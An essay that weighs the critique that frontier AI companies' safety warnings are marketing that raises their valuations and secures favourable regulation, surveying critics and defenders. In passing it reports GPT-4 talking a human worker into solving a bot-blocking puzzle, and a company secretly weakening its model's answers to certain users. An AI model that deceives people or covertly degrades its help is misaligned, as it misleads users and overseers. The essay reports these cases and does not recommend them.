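# Do AI safety warnings raise the strategic status and valuations of frontier AI companies?

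## What the critique claims

In November 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude chatbot, raised $81.3 billion by selling shares to the public for the first time. It was the largest such offering on record, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic raises record $81 billion in IPO at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026). The company had warned in its prospectus, the document that describes a business to potential investors, that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Few public companies, if any, had ever warned that their own technology might cause human extinction, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns AI may pose 'existential risks to humanity' in IPO filing* (2026). Investors ordered about six times as many shares as the company offered.

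Some critics argue that AI companies' warnings about their own products help sell their shares. In this account, people who hear that a product might end the world conclude that it must be very powerful, governments conclude that they cannot ignore the firm that makes it, and lawmakers write rules that smaller competitors cannot afford to follow. Defenders of the companies reply that the concern is older than the companies, that people with nothing to sell share it, and that voicing it has lost the companies money and government favour. The two sides often argue about different claims, because "the warnings are hype" can mean several things, each of which needs its own evidence.

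### Terms

A frontier AI company is a firm that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are examples. A business that builds a customer-service tool on top of Claude is not one.

A risk warning is a public statement by a frontier AI company or its staff that its technology could cause catastrophic harm. For example, Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* reported that on the day Anthropic's shares began trading, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, named misuse of AI and loss of control over increasingly powerful systems among the dangers ahead. Forecasts of mass unemployment are a borderline case. The Straits Times' *AI’s doomsday hype highlights the dark art of marketing* treats them as part of the same marketing as risk warnings, while Judge's *Las advertencias interesadas de las empresas de IA*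 separates the two. There is good reason to separate them, because a forecast that AI will replace workers is also a claim about how much a buyer could save on wages, so it can raise a company's value even if it frightens no one.

A risk factor is narrower than a risk warning. It is a danger to the business that securities rules require a company to disclose to investors when it sells shares to the public. The passages on extinction in Anthropic's prospectus are both, and because the company had to disclose such risks, the passages are hard to use as evidence about marketing. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi even thought that the company had played the danger down.

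Much of the argument depends on what the companies are worth, and one share price can yield several answers. A valuation is the value of the whole company implied by the price investors pay per share. Private funding rounds are usually reported post-money, which includes the cash investors have just put in. In May 2026 Anthropic raised $65 billion at a post-money valuation of $965 billion, according to Patience (2026), in *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*. TheWrap's *Anthropic Prices Blockbuster IPO at $83 a Share, Defying AI Bubble Fears* gives $900 billion for what appears to be the same round, which matches the valuation without the new money. Once a company has listed, an analyst can multiply the share price by the shares outstanding, which people already own, or by the fully diluted count, which adds shares that employees and others may yet receive through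 stock options and similar arrangements. Anthropic's first closing price of $97.17 valued the company at about $1.27 trillion on the shares outstanding and about $1.75 trillion fully diluted, according to The National's *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price after volatile Nasdaq debut* (2026). Those values are 32 per cent and 81 per cent above May's $965 billion, and part of either rise is cash that new shareholders paid in. Any claim that a warning raised a company's value therefore needs to state which basis it uses and apply the same one before and after.

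Revenue figures need the same care. Run-rate revenue is recent revenue, usually one month's, scaled up to a year. Anthropic's was $81 billion at the end of October 2026, but its third-quarter revenue of $16.96 billion comes to about $68 billion a year. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic before the IPO* explains that Anthropic counts all sales of its models through cloud providers as its own revenue, while OpenAI counts only its 20 per cent cut of sales through Microsoft's cloud. In *OpenAI's revenue run rate is $20 billion lower than reported*, Ghosh writes that several outlets gave OpenAI a run rate of nearly $70 billion, while documents shared with its investors showed almost $50 billion for September. Ghosh attributes the gap mainly to an attempt to make the two companies' figures comparable.

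A company has strategic status when governments treat it as a firm on which national security or economic power depends. Such treatment can be unwelcome. After Anthropic refused to give the US military unrestricted access to its models, the Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label usually given to foreign adversaries, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO*. Anthropic said the label could endanger billions of dollars in revenue. Still, the dispute suggests that the military considered the models important.

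Regulatory capture occurs when an industry shapes the rules that govern it for its own benefit, as when taxi owners persuade a city to cap the number of taxi licences. A barrier to entry is a cost that new competitors must bear and that established firms escape or bear more easily. If every developer of large models had to spend $20 million a year on safety audits, a firm with $50 billion in revenue could easily absorb the expense, but a start-up with $30 million might close. This barrier could arise without capture if legislators required the audits to protect the public, without any lobbying from the industry.

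### Three claims in one

The critique contains three claims. The effect claim is that risk warnings raise a company's value or status, or protect it from rivals. The motive claim is that companies issue the warnings to gain those benefits. The truth claim is that the risks are false or exaggerated.

Published versions of the critique usually include more than one of these claims. Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, mainly makes the effect claim, that a warning of extinction can also serve as a sales pitch for the technology's power. Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) adds the truth claim by calling extinction a "fantasy" that distracts from damage AI is already doing. A piece in The Straits Times makes both the motive and effect claims, saying that the companies are "using fear" and that the strategy has "worked brilliantly".

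Replies to the critique can make the same mistake. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, points out that the leaders who now give these warnings gave the same ones before they had AI companies. That is good evidence against the crude form of the motive claim, but not against the effect claim, because warnings they sincerely believed before they had companies can still become profitable once they have something to sell.

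None of the three claims entails another. Suppose, for example, that a firm that supplies quarries develops a new explosive. Its chief chemist tests it, is horrified, and truthfully tells newspapers that one mishandled crate could flatten a street. Quarry owners read the story, learn that the explosive is stronger than anything on the market, and order it. The firm's share price rises because of a warning that was both sincere and correct.

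Even if the chemist cares only about her stock options and rings the newspapers because she expects orders, the crate can still flatten the street. If she rings them for the same reason but the warning frightens the quarries' insurers and the orders stop, the claim about her motive is true but the claim about the warning's effect is false. She might also have misplaced a decimal point and believed the result, in which case she has exaggerated the danger without being dishonest.

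A real episode can bear on more than one of these claims. In 2019 OpenAI held back a language model, GPT-2, as too dangerous for general release, then released it later. According to The Straits Times, the only result was greater intrigue about the company's work. If so, the episode supports the truth claim for that one model, and the intrigue slightly supports the effect claim. The lack of harm doesn't show what OpenAI's staff believed in 2019.

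### What a motive can and cannot show

AI may be dangerous even if a company profits when people think so. Concluding that it is safe because the company profits is what philosophers call the genetic fallacy, the mistake of judging a belief by where it came from instead of by the evidence for and against it. Whether a model can help a novice build a weapon, for example, depends on the model's capabilities and not on the company's motive for warning about them.

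Inferring that a claim is false because the speaker benefits from being believed also leads to a contradiction when applied to both sides of the debate. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) lists Nick Clegg among the sceptics. He was then president of global affairs at Meta, which also develops AI. Meta had commercial reasons to call the extreme dangers speculative, just as Anthropic may have commercial reasons to call them real. By this inference, both companies would be wrong, even where they contradict each other.

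A company's motive affects how much weight its warning deserves, because a warning is evidence of danger only to the extent that the company would have been less likely to issue it if there were no danger. Suppose a reader initially thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a danger is real. She believes the company would warn with probability 90 per cent if the danger were real and 30 per cent if it were not. The warning is then three times as likely if the danger is real, so her estimate should rise to 25 per cent. But if warnings pay so well that the company would issue them with probability 90 per cent either way, her estimate should stay at 10 per cent. Even a proven motive would not justify lowering it to zero, because the motive can make the warning worthless as evidence but does not change the other evidence.

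That is a fair reason to ask for outside verification, especially where only the company holds the test results. Some warnings are easier to verify than others. In CBS News' *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path*, Amodei answered the charge of safety theatre by saying that some of his claims "can be verified now" and that others will depend on the future. The distinction is sound. Anthropic said in 2026 that its Mythos model could find unknown flaws in operating systems, and an outside engineer can check whether such a flaw is real. An Anthropic researcher's estimate of a greater than 10 per cent chance that AI could kill humans within a decade cannot be checked this way. Outsiders can check only the reasoning behind it, and perhaps the researcher's record on nearer predictions.

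### The causal chain

Of the three claims, the effect claim can be tested most directly against share prices, filings and laws. In its fullest form, it says that a warning changes what people believe about the models' capability, those beliefs draw government attention, the attention leads to rules, and the rules raise the profits that investors expect from the company that gave the warning.

At each step, the right comparison is with the same company selling the same products but saying nothing alarming. Nobody can observe that company, and warnings were not the only thing that could have affected valuations. Anthropic's run-rate revenue was $9 billion at the end of 2025, $47 billion in late May 2026 and $81 billion by the end of October. A valuation that rose over that period, while the company was issuing warnings, might have risen just as much because of sales alone.

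A warning can change beliefs about capability only if listeners infer strength from danger. Alexander describes the supposed inference as being that a system clever enough to wipe out humanity can surely handle office work. The warning must also tell listeners something they haven't already learned from the product. A programmer who runs Claude on her own code every day has better evidence of its capability than any press statement. Warnings should therefore change beliefs most among people with little experience of the products, and about models that outsiders cannot yet try.

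Swoboda and colleagues examined the related premise that talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, and found no evidence for it. Funding for generative AI had grown nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but they think the success of ChatGPT explains both the funding and the worry. Their analysis is philosophical rather than statistical, and its figures end well before the warnings and share sales of 2026. It leaves the burden of proof with the critics but does not show that they are wrong. Peck (2026), in *AI doomerism isn't on investors' list of worries*, called the prospect of an AI apocalypse "surprisingly bullish". But investors who are not worried by a warning may be ignoring it rather than paying more because of it.

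For the critique to hold, government attention must result from the warnings rather than from accidents, academics who say the same things, or the companies' size. Swoboda and colleagues note that executives in other industries, including tobacco and energy, have long dominated policy discussions, typically by minimising risks. They attribute the prominence of AI executives to the power and resources these people already had. The attention must also help the companies, and an official who fully believes a warning may decide either to buy from the company or to restrain it.

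Attention then has to produce rules that protect the firms giving the warnings from competitors, and it may produce no rules at all. In 2024 Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, signed several bills on present-day problems such as deepfakes but vetoed one on catastrophic risk from the largest models, partly because it could burden the state's AI companies. The vetoed bill also illustrates a difficulty for the critique, because a rule that covers only the largest models applies to the firms that give the warnings. To protect those firms from competitors, it would have to cover smaller developers too, or stop rivals from growing large enough to be covered.

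Finally, the rules have to hurt rivals more than the company itself, and the company has to win enough of their lost business to outweigh its own compliance costs and delays. Competitors beyond the reach of the rules, such as developers abroad, make this less likely. Anthropic told its investors that a serious accident involving any company's frontier model could bring "sweeping regulatory responses that could adversely affect our business", according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. Lawyers draft such passages defensively, so this is weak evidence of what management expects. Still, new rules could lower expected profits as easily as raise them.

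If each of the four steps has a 60 per cent chance of holding, given that the earlier ones hold, the whole chain has a chance of about 13 per cent. But parts of the critique can be true without the whole chain. Beliefs about capability can raise expected profits with no official involved, when customers buy more or investors pay more. Judge describes another short route, in which existential risk gives the companies a justification for limiting further capital spending, which reassures creditors who want cash outflows contained. If lawmakers never pass a rule that hampers a competitor, the claim about regulation fails, but the claim that fear sells shares could still be true.

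## Who has made the critique, and in what versions

The critique started as a complaint about critics of technology companies. In 2021 Lee Vinsel, a professor of science, technology and society at Virginia Tech, published an essay called *You're Doing It Wrong: Notes on Criticism and Technology Hype*. He objected to academics and journalists who accept a company's boasts about its product but present them as threats instead of promises. For example, if a firm claims that its software can steer people's choices, such a critic announces the end of free will without asking whether the software works. Vinsel called this kind of criticism "criti-hype".

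Vinsel was mainly making a truth claim, that the feared powers were often imaginary, and a modest effect claim, that critics gave the companies free publicity. He needed no motive claim about the companies, because in his account outsiders were spreading the fear. When he appeared on a Vice podcast about AI, the introduction blamed the sellers instead, describing tales of technological ruin as "what people tell you when they're selling something". Vinsel continued to criticize academics, and by 2024, according to NEPC's *Start Where the Pain Is*, he was complaining that scholars who publicly deplore technology's harms keep studying products too new to have caused any. That complaint fits AI less well now that chatbots are in ordinary use.

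### Critics of corporate power

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on dangers from technology, published an open letter asking for a six-month pause in training any model more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4. More than 1,000 people had signed by the time Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, answered it in their newsletter, AI Snake Oil. In *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks*, they agreed that AI posed risks to jobs, safety and the quality of information, but not in the way the letter implied. Techdirt reported that Narayanan called some of the letter's questions "ridiculous". But he also tweeted that they were valid long-term concerns that people had "strategically deployed to divert attention from present harms".

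That is a motive claim, and the pause letter is poor evidence for it. A company that used fear to sell its models would be unlikely to ask for a halt to training better ones unless it had fallen behind. Two months later Narayanan co-wrote an argument that doesn't depend on anyone's motives. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (Lazar, Howard and Narayanan, 2023) argues that, judging by history, the greatest risks come from the people who control a technology. In 2025 he and Kapoor argued in *AI as Normal Technology* that AI will spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did. Readers can assess this truth claim without knowing what any chief executive privately believes.

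Other critics of the companies made all three claims together. Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging app Signal, said in 2023 that belief in existential risk was a "quasi-religious ideology" without scientific support and that large technology companies were using it to promote their products, according to Business Insider's *AI's most famous leaders are in a huge fight* (2023). The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna made a similar case that year in Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, and at book length in *The AI Con* (2025). They said AI was already causing harm through wrongful arrests, surveillance, defamation and deepfake pornography. Bender told the BBC for its article *Why AI companies want you to be afraid of them* (2026) that the latest warnings were part of a "pattern of unsubstantiated claims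 of power". She added that they drew attention away from environmental destruction and the exploitation of workers, according to Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026).

Bender and Hanna's examples are good evidence that AI does harm now, but weaker evidence of distraction, meaning that legislators or newspapers do less about wrongful arrests because they have heard about extinction. The reverse seems to have happened in California in 2024, when the governor signed bills on present-day harms and vetoed the one on catastrophic risk.

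Kayser-Bril (2026) made the boldest claim about motive in this group, in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*. He began with a December 1953 meeting at the Plaza Hotel in New York, where executives of several US cigarette companies decided to answer the evidence against smoking by asking for more research. He argued that the AI industry protects itself in a radically different way, by flooding the debate with potential future risks. The cigarette case is persuasive because historians know about the meeting. Without a similar record of AI executives choosing their tactic, their constant talk of future risks could also come from sincere worry.

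This group's most concrete evidence is about one story. When OpenAI released GPT-4, it published a system card, a document about a model's training and failures. The card described how GPT-4 had talked a human worker into solving an online puzzle that keeps bots out. Quanta Magazine (2026) pointed out that this account left out the prompts and interventions of the people running the test. Anyone can compare the two accounts, so this supports the truth claim for that episode. The magazine suggested that OpenAI left these details out "perhaps" because a scary story is "the best advertising money can't buy", and that hedge seems appropriate.

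### Defenders of open models

In late 2023 Andrew Ng, who co-founded the Google Brain research team, told The Australian Financial Review that some large companies were creating fear of human extinction from AI because they would rather not compete with open source. He said the fear had become "a weapon for lobbyists". A company that sells access to a closed model may lose customers to a free open-weight model, whose developer publishes its weights, the numbers that training produces, so that anyone can download, run and modify it.

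Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, took Ng's side but made a slightly different claim. He told Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two eminent researchers who had warned of extinction, that they were "inadvertently helping" companies that wanted to ban open models. His claim was about the effect of their warnings and didn't question their sincerity. Hinton had replied to Ng that he left Google so he could speak freely about the threat. That is a good reply to anyone who calls the whole idea a corporate plot, but it doesn't address LeCun's version, in which companies benefit from sincere warnings.

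Ng developed his case in *Written Statement of Andrew Ng*, submitted to the US Senate's AI Insight Forum. He wrote that large companies had an incentive to hype fear so that licensing and reporting rules would "pull up the ladder" behind them, though he granted that some frightened people were sincere. He also argued that the risk itself was tiny and, unusually, put numbers on it. He guessed at a 0.1 per cent chance that a leading system goes rogue and adopts a goal that involves wiping out humanity, a 1 per cent chance that other leading systems fail to raise the alarm or stop it, and a 1 per cent chance that it gains the means. Multiplying these gives one in 10 million over 100 years. Ng called the calculation hypothetical, and the result is very sensitive to the guesses. If each of the three is ten times likelier than he thought, it becomes one in 10,000.

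A year later, Ng made one of the clearest statements of the argument about valuations in *The Psychology of AI Doom*, a Halloween letter to readers of his newsletter, The Batch. He wrote that a few entrepreneurs, whom he didn't name, had used the supposed dangers of their technology to interest investors, on the reasoning that anything able to destroy the world must be worth a lot. He also described how a person might become more alarmist without planning to deceive anyone. They make a mild warning, enjoy the attention, make a stronger one, and then feel bound to stay consistent. If that is common, the claim about motives is harder to test than either side assumes, because the incentive would work by changing what people believe. Ng concluded that any particular person's motives are hard to guess.

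Ng (2026), in *Open Platforms Beat Power Plays*, accused Anthropic of using "safety" arguments to hinder potential competitors. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5, a version of its Mythos model with extra safeguards, and had restricted developers from using it to build competing language models. At first it secretly weakened its answers to users who seemed to be doing such work, and it began telling them only after a backlash. The restriction did hinder potential competitors, so it is much better evidence of the effect than Ng's earlier list of incentives. It is less decisive about the motive, since a company that feared rapid progress in AI would also have reason not to help others speed it up. Ng doesn't object to every rule. The same month, in *AI Regulations Must Balance Innovation and Risk*, he judged a White House order on frontier models a reasonable compromise.

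LeCun has repeated his charge for three years with new examples. In 2023 he blamed calls for regulation on a "superiority complex" among companies that trusted only themselves to build AI safely, according to The Decoder's *Meta's AI chief says OpenAI's and Google Deepmind's AI optimism is overblown*. In late 2025 Anthropic reported a cyberattack that AI had carried out with almost no human oversight, and Senator Chris Murphy responded by calling for tougher regulation. LeCun then accused companies like Anthropic of using questionable studies to frighten politicians into rules that would disadvantage open models, according to The Decoder's *LeCun accuses Anthropic of exploiting AI cyberattack fears for regulatory capture*. The episode shows a warning drawing a politician's attention, which is one step in the causal chain, but a senator's call for regulation is still far from a law.

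In May 2026 LeCun responded to forecasts of mass unemployment by saying, "Don't listen to CEOs." He said they have an interest in making their products seem powerful, and recommended listening to economists instead (Angelo, 2026, *An AI ‘godfather’ says CEOs hyping job loss are ‘extremely destructive’*).

On 22 July, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) observed that companies with closed models stand to benefit from greater scrutiny of open ones. Within days, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Google, OpenAI and dozens of other firms had signed a letter urging Washington not to restrict open weights. Anthropic was the most prominent company that didn't sign. Amodei said he had "never advocated" a ban, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). The list of signatories doesn't fit well with the simplest form of the critique,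 which is that companies warn of extreme dangers to get open models restricted. OpenAI and Google both sell closed models, and leaders of both have given such warnings, yet both companies publicly opposed the restrictions. Signing a letter is easy, however, and the companies may ask for something different in private.

### Opponents of regulation

Marc Andreessen, a co-founder of the venture capital firm a16z, is less concerned with open models than with new rules of almost any kind. In June 2023 he described fear of AI as a moral panic in which sincere "Baptists" preach and "Bootleggers" take advantage, as SiliconANGLE (2023) reported. The names come from American Prohibition, when churchgoers campaigned for the ban and smugglers profited from it. The bootleggers he had in mind were the big companies asking for regulation, according to Confino (2023), in *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen rips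 the ‘big companies’*. Andreessen can therefore concede that most people who warn about AI are sincere and still accuse the companies of exploiting the fear.

His firm was blunter in a Wall Street Journal op-ed, writing that the "true purpose" of the companies' calls for regulation was to suppress open-source innovation and deter competition. The op-ed quoted leaders of Microsoft, OpenAI and Google DeepMind asking for stronger safeguards or warning about open models. Those quotations show that the executives wanted controls, but not why. In a later article, a16z extended the charge to advocacy groups, arguing that they help entrench the largest companies while talking about protecting the public.

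David Sacks, a venture capitalist who has advised the Trump administration on AI, makes the same accusation against Anthropic specifically. In August 2026 he again accused it of using fear to win rules that only Anthropic can easily follow, according to Fortune (2026). The same article reports second-hand that Amodei thought Anthropic might one day be the only private company in the world. Even if he did say so, expecting that outcome would not show that Anthropic issues warnings to bring it about.

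Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip-maker Nvidia, shares parts of both this argument and the one about open models. At a technology fair in Paris in 2025, he said that he disagreed with almost everything Amodei said, and described Amodei as believing that AI is so frightening that only Anthropic should build it. In July 2026, he used his first post on X to promote the letter about open weights. According to PPC Land, he wrote that the world needs both closed and open frontier models and that open ones strengthen safety. Neither statement contains evidence about why Anthropic issues warnings.

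### Doom trolling and safety as a brand

A different complaint is that the companies don't act as if they believe their own warnings, which Cal Newport, a computer scientist and author, calls "doom trolling". In June 2026 he compared Anthropic's latest report on AI systems that improve themselves to Ford announcing in a handsome brochure that its pickup trucks might burst into flames and that nothing could be done while less cautious carmakers existed. In *Dear AI Companies*, he argued that the companies must stop at once and try to stop everyone else if they believe their products could cause disaster, and that otherwise they are spreading anxiety for the benefit of their shareholders.

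The dilemma omits the possibility that a company believes its competitors will build dangerous systems whether or not it stops, and that it can reduce the danger by staying in the race. That belief is convenient and may be wrong, but a company that holds it is neither lying about the danger nor obviously obliged to quit. Newport finds the same excuse absurd from a carmaker, partly because one carmaker's cars don't become more likely to catch fire when another leaves the market. Much of the disagreement between the two sides is about whether the same is true of AI.

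Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) says that the companies work with new models weeks before release and see early data on later ones, so they are often warning about progress that nobody else can observe. An honest warning may therefore sound false, or like marketing, to people who use the current products.

Some people who accuse the companies of using safety as a brand take the risks seriously. They think the danger is real and the companies do too little about it. Transformer's *Dario Amodei’s warnings don’t add up* comes close to this position, asking why Amodei's policy proposals are so timid if he thinks extreme danger is near. The article suggests that he wants Anthropic to seem "reasonable", and that by asking for so little he makes it easy to dismiss him as another executive trying to shape regulation in his favour. Newport and Transformer both see a mismatch between words and actions,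 but Newport wants the companies to tone down their warnings, while Transformer wants Amodei to ask for more.

### Where the versions contradict one another

These critics agree that the warnings serve the companies but agree on little else, even though people often cite them together.

| Version | Is the technology dangerous? | What do the warnings do to regulation? | What should governments do? |
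|---|---|---|---|
| Critics of corporate power | Yes, through harms it already causes | Divert or delay it | Regulate present harms |
| Defenders of open models | Far less than the companies say | Bring rules that shut out free models | Protect open models and regulate particular uses |
| Opponents of regulation | Not enough to justify panic | Bring rules that burden start-ups | Add few new rules |
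| Safety advocates | Yes, perhaps catastrophically | Achieve too little, because the companies ask for too little | Constrain the companies more |

Versions of the critique conflict most sharply over regulation. In 2023 the AI Now Institute carried an article arguing that talk of all-powerful AI encourages investment and weakens the case for regulating the industry. Ng and Andreessen think such talk produces regulation. Both could be right if the warnings led to licences for future models but held back rules on data or working conditions, so each side needs to specify which rules it means. As it stands, one critic can count a new law as evidence of regulatory capture while another counts the lack of one as evidence of distraction, so neither outcome tests the critique's claims about "regulation" in general.

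The critics also disagree about whether the technology is weak or strong. LeCun seems to hold both views. In June 2026 he told a United Nations meeting that large language models are "not very smart" outside coding and mathematics, and that control of AI by a handful of companies endangers democracy, according to a transcript published by Belshaw (2026) in *On the importance of Open Source AI*. The two claims can fit together, because a mediocre system that answers most of the world's questions could distort politics a good deal without being clever enough to escape human control. But LeCun contradicts the safety advocates, who share his dislike of Anthropic's publicity but think that future systems could be clever enough to escape.

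Ng's writing from 2026 includes an example that counts against the effect claim. Shortly after Anthropic released Fable 5, the US government restricted exports of that model and Mythos, and Anthropic switched Fable off for every user worldwide. Ng thought the controls were unjustified, but he pointed out that when a company engages in "fear-based marketing", the government is more likely to believe it. If he is right, Anthropic's warnings helped take one of its own products off the market.

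The industry might be just as concentrated without any safety warnings. Konwinski (2026), who favours open research, notes in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* that a new frontier model costs billions of dollars to train and that computing power on that scale is increasingly scarce. Those costs keep out universities and start-ups even without safety laws. Defenders of open models who blame the warnings for concentration need to show how much the warnings add to it.

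### What the critics stand to gain

Many of these critics have interests of their own, which should be examined along with Amodei's. Ng founded DeepLearning.AI, which teaches people to build with AI, and was chief executive of Landing AI when he accused firms of lobbying "under the guise of 'safety'", according to GovCIO Media's *Why AI Needs Open Source, Competition Amid Regulation*. His businesses benefit if many people can build with cheap models. He has said publicly that he favours open source.

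LeCun made his early charges while working for Meta, which was giving away its Llama models. The Decoder noted that Meta may have hoped to make them a common platform for other developers. LeCun has since left Meta and kept the same opinions, which counts against the idea that Meta's interests explained them. Amodei's warnings from before he had a company count against the crude motive claim about him in the same way. But LeCun's new company is a bet that a different kind of AI will succeed where language models fail, so he still gains when investors think less of language models.

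Andreessen's firm invests in start-ups that regulation might burden, and it runs a political programme on their behalf. Nvidia sells chips to companies that train or run models, whether open or closed, and a government persuaded by Huang's argument for national "sovereignty" in AI will probably need to buy chips. Amodei has supported limits on sales of advanced chips to China, and those limits would take customers away from Nvidia. The critics in universities have less money at stake, though Bender, Hanna and Newport all sell books. Ng has questioned the motives of people who warn about AI, writing that non-profits raise funds to fight "phantoms" and that individuals earn speaking fees from alarm, though critics of the warnings presumably earn speaking fees too.

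Heads of frontier companies also make the critique against competitors. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, compared Anthropic to a firm that announces it has built a bomb and offers to sell you a shelter for $100 million, which he called "incredible marketing". Olson (2026) recalls in *AI’s White Collar Wipeout Is All Part of the Hype* that Altman himself said "We face existential risk" in 2023.

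Critics' own interests can lead them to exaggerate too. In a statement to the Senate forum, Casado, a partner at a16z, defended open models partly by claiming that the industry had recently worked out how to explain how AI models reach their conclusions. It had not, and researchers still can't fully do this. A senator who believed him would have thought the models safer than they were, while a16z accuses the frontier companies of encouraging the opposite error, that models are more dangerous than they are.

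As with the companies' own warnings, these interests don't prove the critics wrong, but they make unsupported opinions about motives weak evidence. The most useful claims are those an outsider can verify, such as those about the missing prompts in OpenAI's story or the restrictions on Fable 5.

### Does calling it hype miss the point?

Hagen Blix, a cognitive scientist, and Ingeborg Glimmer dislike the companies as much as these other critics do, but think much of the critique is aimed at the wrong target. In *Deflating “Hype” Won’t Save Us*, they argue that calling a tool hype is a technical claim that it can't do what its seller promises. They accept Bender and Hanna's point that the industry's boasts are advertising, but the advertising is for investors and employers, and workers who hear that software will soon do their jobs take it as a threat.

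The threat of replacement by AI can weaken workers' bargaining position, and may lower their wages, even if claims about AI's abilities are false. A substitute needn't be as good as the worker if it is much cheaper. Blix and Glimmer compare this to fast fashion, which took over much of the market with clothes that wear out in months. They imagine employers paying junior programmers as unskilled labour after a few weeks' training in prompting, or having one licensed therapist supervise ten chat windows. Showing that the software is a poor therapist would do little to help therapists who had already lost their jobs to it.

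They make a similar point about government surveillance. The US State Department has used AI to scan social media for visa holders whose speech it dislikes. Such a system will flag the wrong people, but those errors may help officials if they want to frighten many people into silence.

An article from the LPE Project reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about work. Its author agrees that employers use the threat of replacement to get harder work for lower pay. But some companies that claimed to have replaced staff with AI later quietly rehired them or hired gig workers. The article says that the hype makes such tactics possible, so policymakers should reject the hype.

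Which of them is right probably depends on the job. Where customers will accept cheaper and worse work, as they did with clothes, Blix and Glimmer's argument holds and exposing the exaggeration changes little. Where the software fails so badly that the employer has to rehire, workers who know this can challenge the threat to replace them. Angelo cites a fall in unemployment among Americans aged 20 to 24, from 9.2 per cent in September 2025 to 6.4 per cent the following March, as a sign that the predicted collapse in jobs hasn't arrived. National employment figures like these won't settle the disagreement, because Blix and Glimmer predict worse jobs at lower pay, and people who take those jobs count as employed.

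## How a warning of danger could raise a company's value

According to Ng, some entrepreneurs reason that a technology able to destroy the world must be worth a lot. A warning of danger could raise a company's value in several ways. Investors might take the danger as evidence that the product is powerful, or imagine a larger market for it. Customers might feel compelled to buy AI to defend themselves against AI. The warning might also bring the company attention. Any of these effects could occur without the others, but the company's value would rise only if together they outweighed the costs that the warning led investors to expect.

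### Danger as evidence of capability

A warning about an AI model can raise its developer's value if the danger comes from a capability that customers want. Other warnings point to a defect, and some do both. When Anthropic said that its Mythos model could find unknown flaws in operating systems, software companies could infer that it would also find flaws in their own products, a service they would pay for. A warning that a company might lose control of its model also suggests great capability, but it gives customers a reason to doubt that the model will do what they ask.

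Some catastrophic risks don't require a very capable general system. Swoboda and colleagues give the example of research on biological weapons, where the worry extends to specialised tools for biological design. Such a tool might help someone make a pathogen but be unable to answer customers' emails, so a warning about it would give investors little evidence of how much office work its maker could automate.

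In 2024 whistleblowers complained to the US Securities and Exchange Commission that OpenAI had used restrictive agreements to stop employees from alerting regulators to safety risks. Swoboda and colleagues take this as a sign that OpenAI wanted less discussion of harm. If the allegation is right, the company can't have thought that every warning was good for business. It could still have welcomed warnings that made its models sound powerful while discouraging those that made it sound careless.

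Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024) give the fullest list of supposed benefits in *Views on AI aren't binary*. They write that talk of existential risk makes a company's technology seem sophisticated, makes its jobs sound important to recruits, shapes regulation in its favour and encourages investment. They state this as fact, but a few pages earlier they list whether companies benefit from such talk as a question on which people disagree. For the claim about investment they cite a 2023 Nature editorial, one of the sources of the causal claim that Swoboda and colleagues found unsupported.

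### A larger imagined market

An investor who thinks of AI as software will probably estimate its future sales from what businesses spend on software. An investor who thinks AI could outwit humanity may conclude that it could do most office work and estimate its sales from what businesses spend on wages. Suppose a company spends $2 million a year on software and $40 million on wages. An AI supplier would earn $100,000 a year from sales equal to 5 per cent of the software budget, and $2 million from sales equal to 5 per cent of the wage bill.

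Promises about AI's benefits could enlarge the imagined market as much as warnings could, which is a problem for the critique. Dario Amodei has written one major essay on AI's risks and another on its benefits (Gioino, 2026, *What Anthropic's Dario Amodei can learn from the airline industry's painful lesson*). A system that can cure most diseases would have to be about as capable as one that could escape its makers' control. Warnings would add to the effect of promises only if investors found them more believable, perhaps because a company seems to be speaking against its own interest when it calls its product dangerous.

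### Spending on defence

In September 2026, in the week when people inside Anthropic said publicly that AI could get out of control and destroy humanity, Peck, reporting for Axios, asked analysts and investors whether such talk worried them, including Mandeep Singh, head of technology research at Bloomberg Intelligence. Peck explains that if models really are that dangerous, companies and governments will have to buy AI to defend against the danger, so spending on it is no longer optional.

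A warning of danger could create demand for defence, which is easiest to imagine in computer security. A bank that believes criminals are using AI to search its systems for weaknesses can't safely delay buying an AI system that finds them first, as it could with one that drafts letters. The argument applies best to moderate dangers. The most extreme warnings, such as those of human extinction, create the least obvious demand because no product on sale would protect the bank.

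The extra spending also may not go to the company that issued the warning. In Altman's comparison with a seller of bomb shelters, a frightened customer can still buy a shelter from someone else. Peck says that defensive spending is good for any AI company. If so, competitors that said nothing share the benefit, while the company that issued the warning bears most of the suspicion of exaggerating. A single company would therefore have less reason to issue warnings than the industry as a whole would.

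### Attention, and the investors who shrug

Most simply, a warning can raise a company's value by getting the company talked about, even by people who don't believe the warning. Singh said the attention Anthropic was getting is "what you want when you are doing an IPO roadshow", the round of meetings where a company pitches its shares before listing. News organisations have their own incentive to publicise such warnings because, as Bristow and colleagues note, sensational stories bring them readers and revenue.

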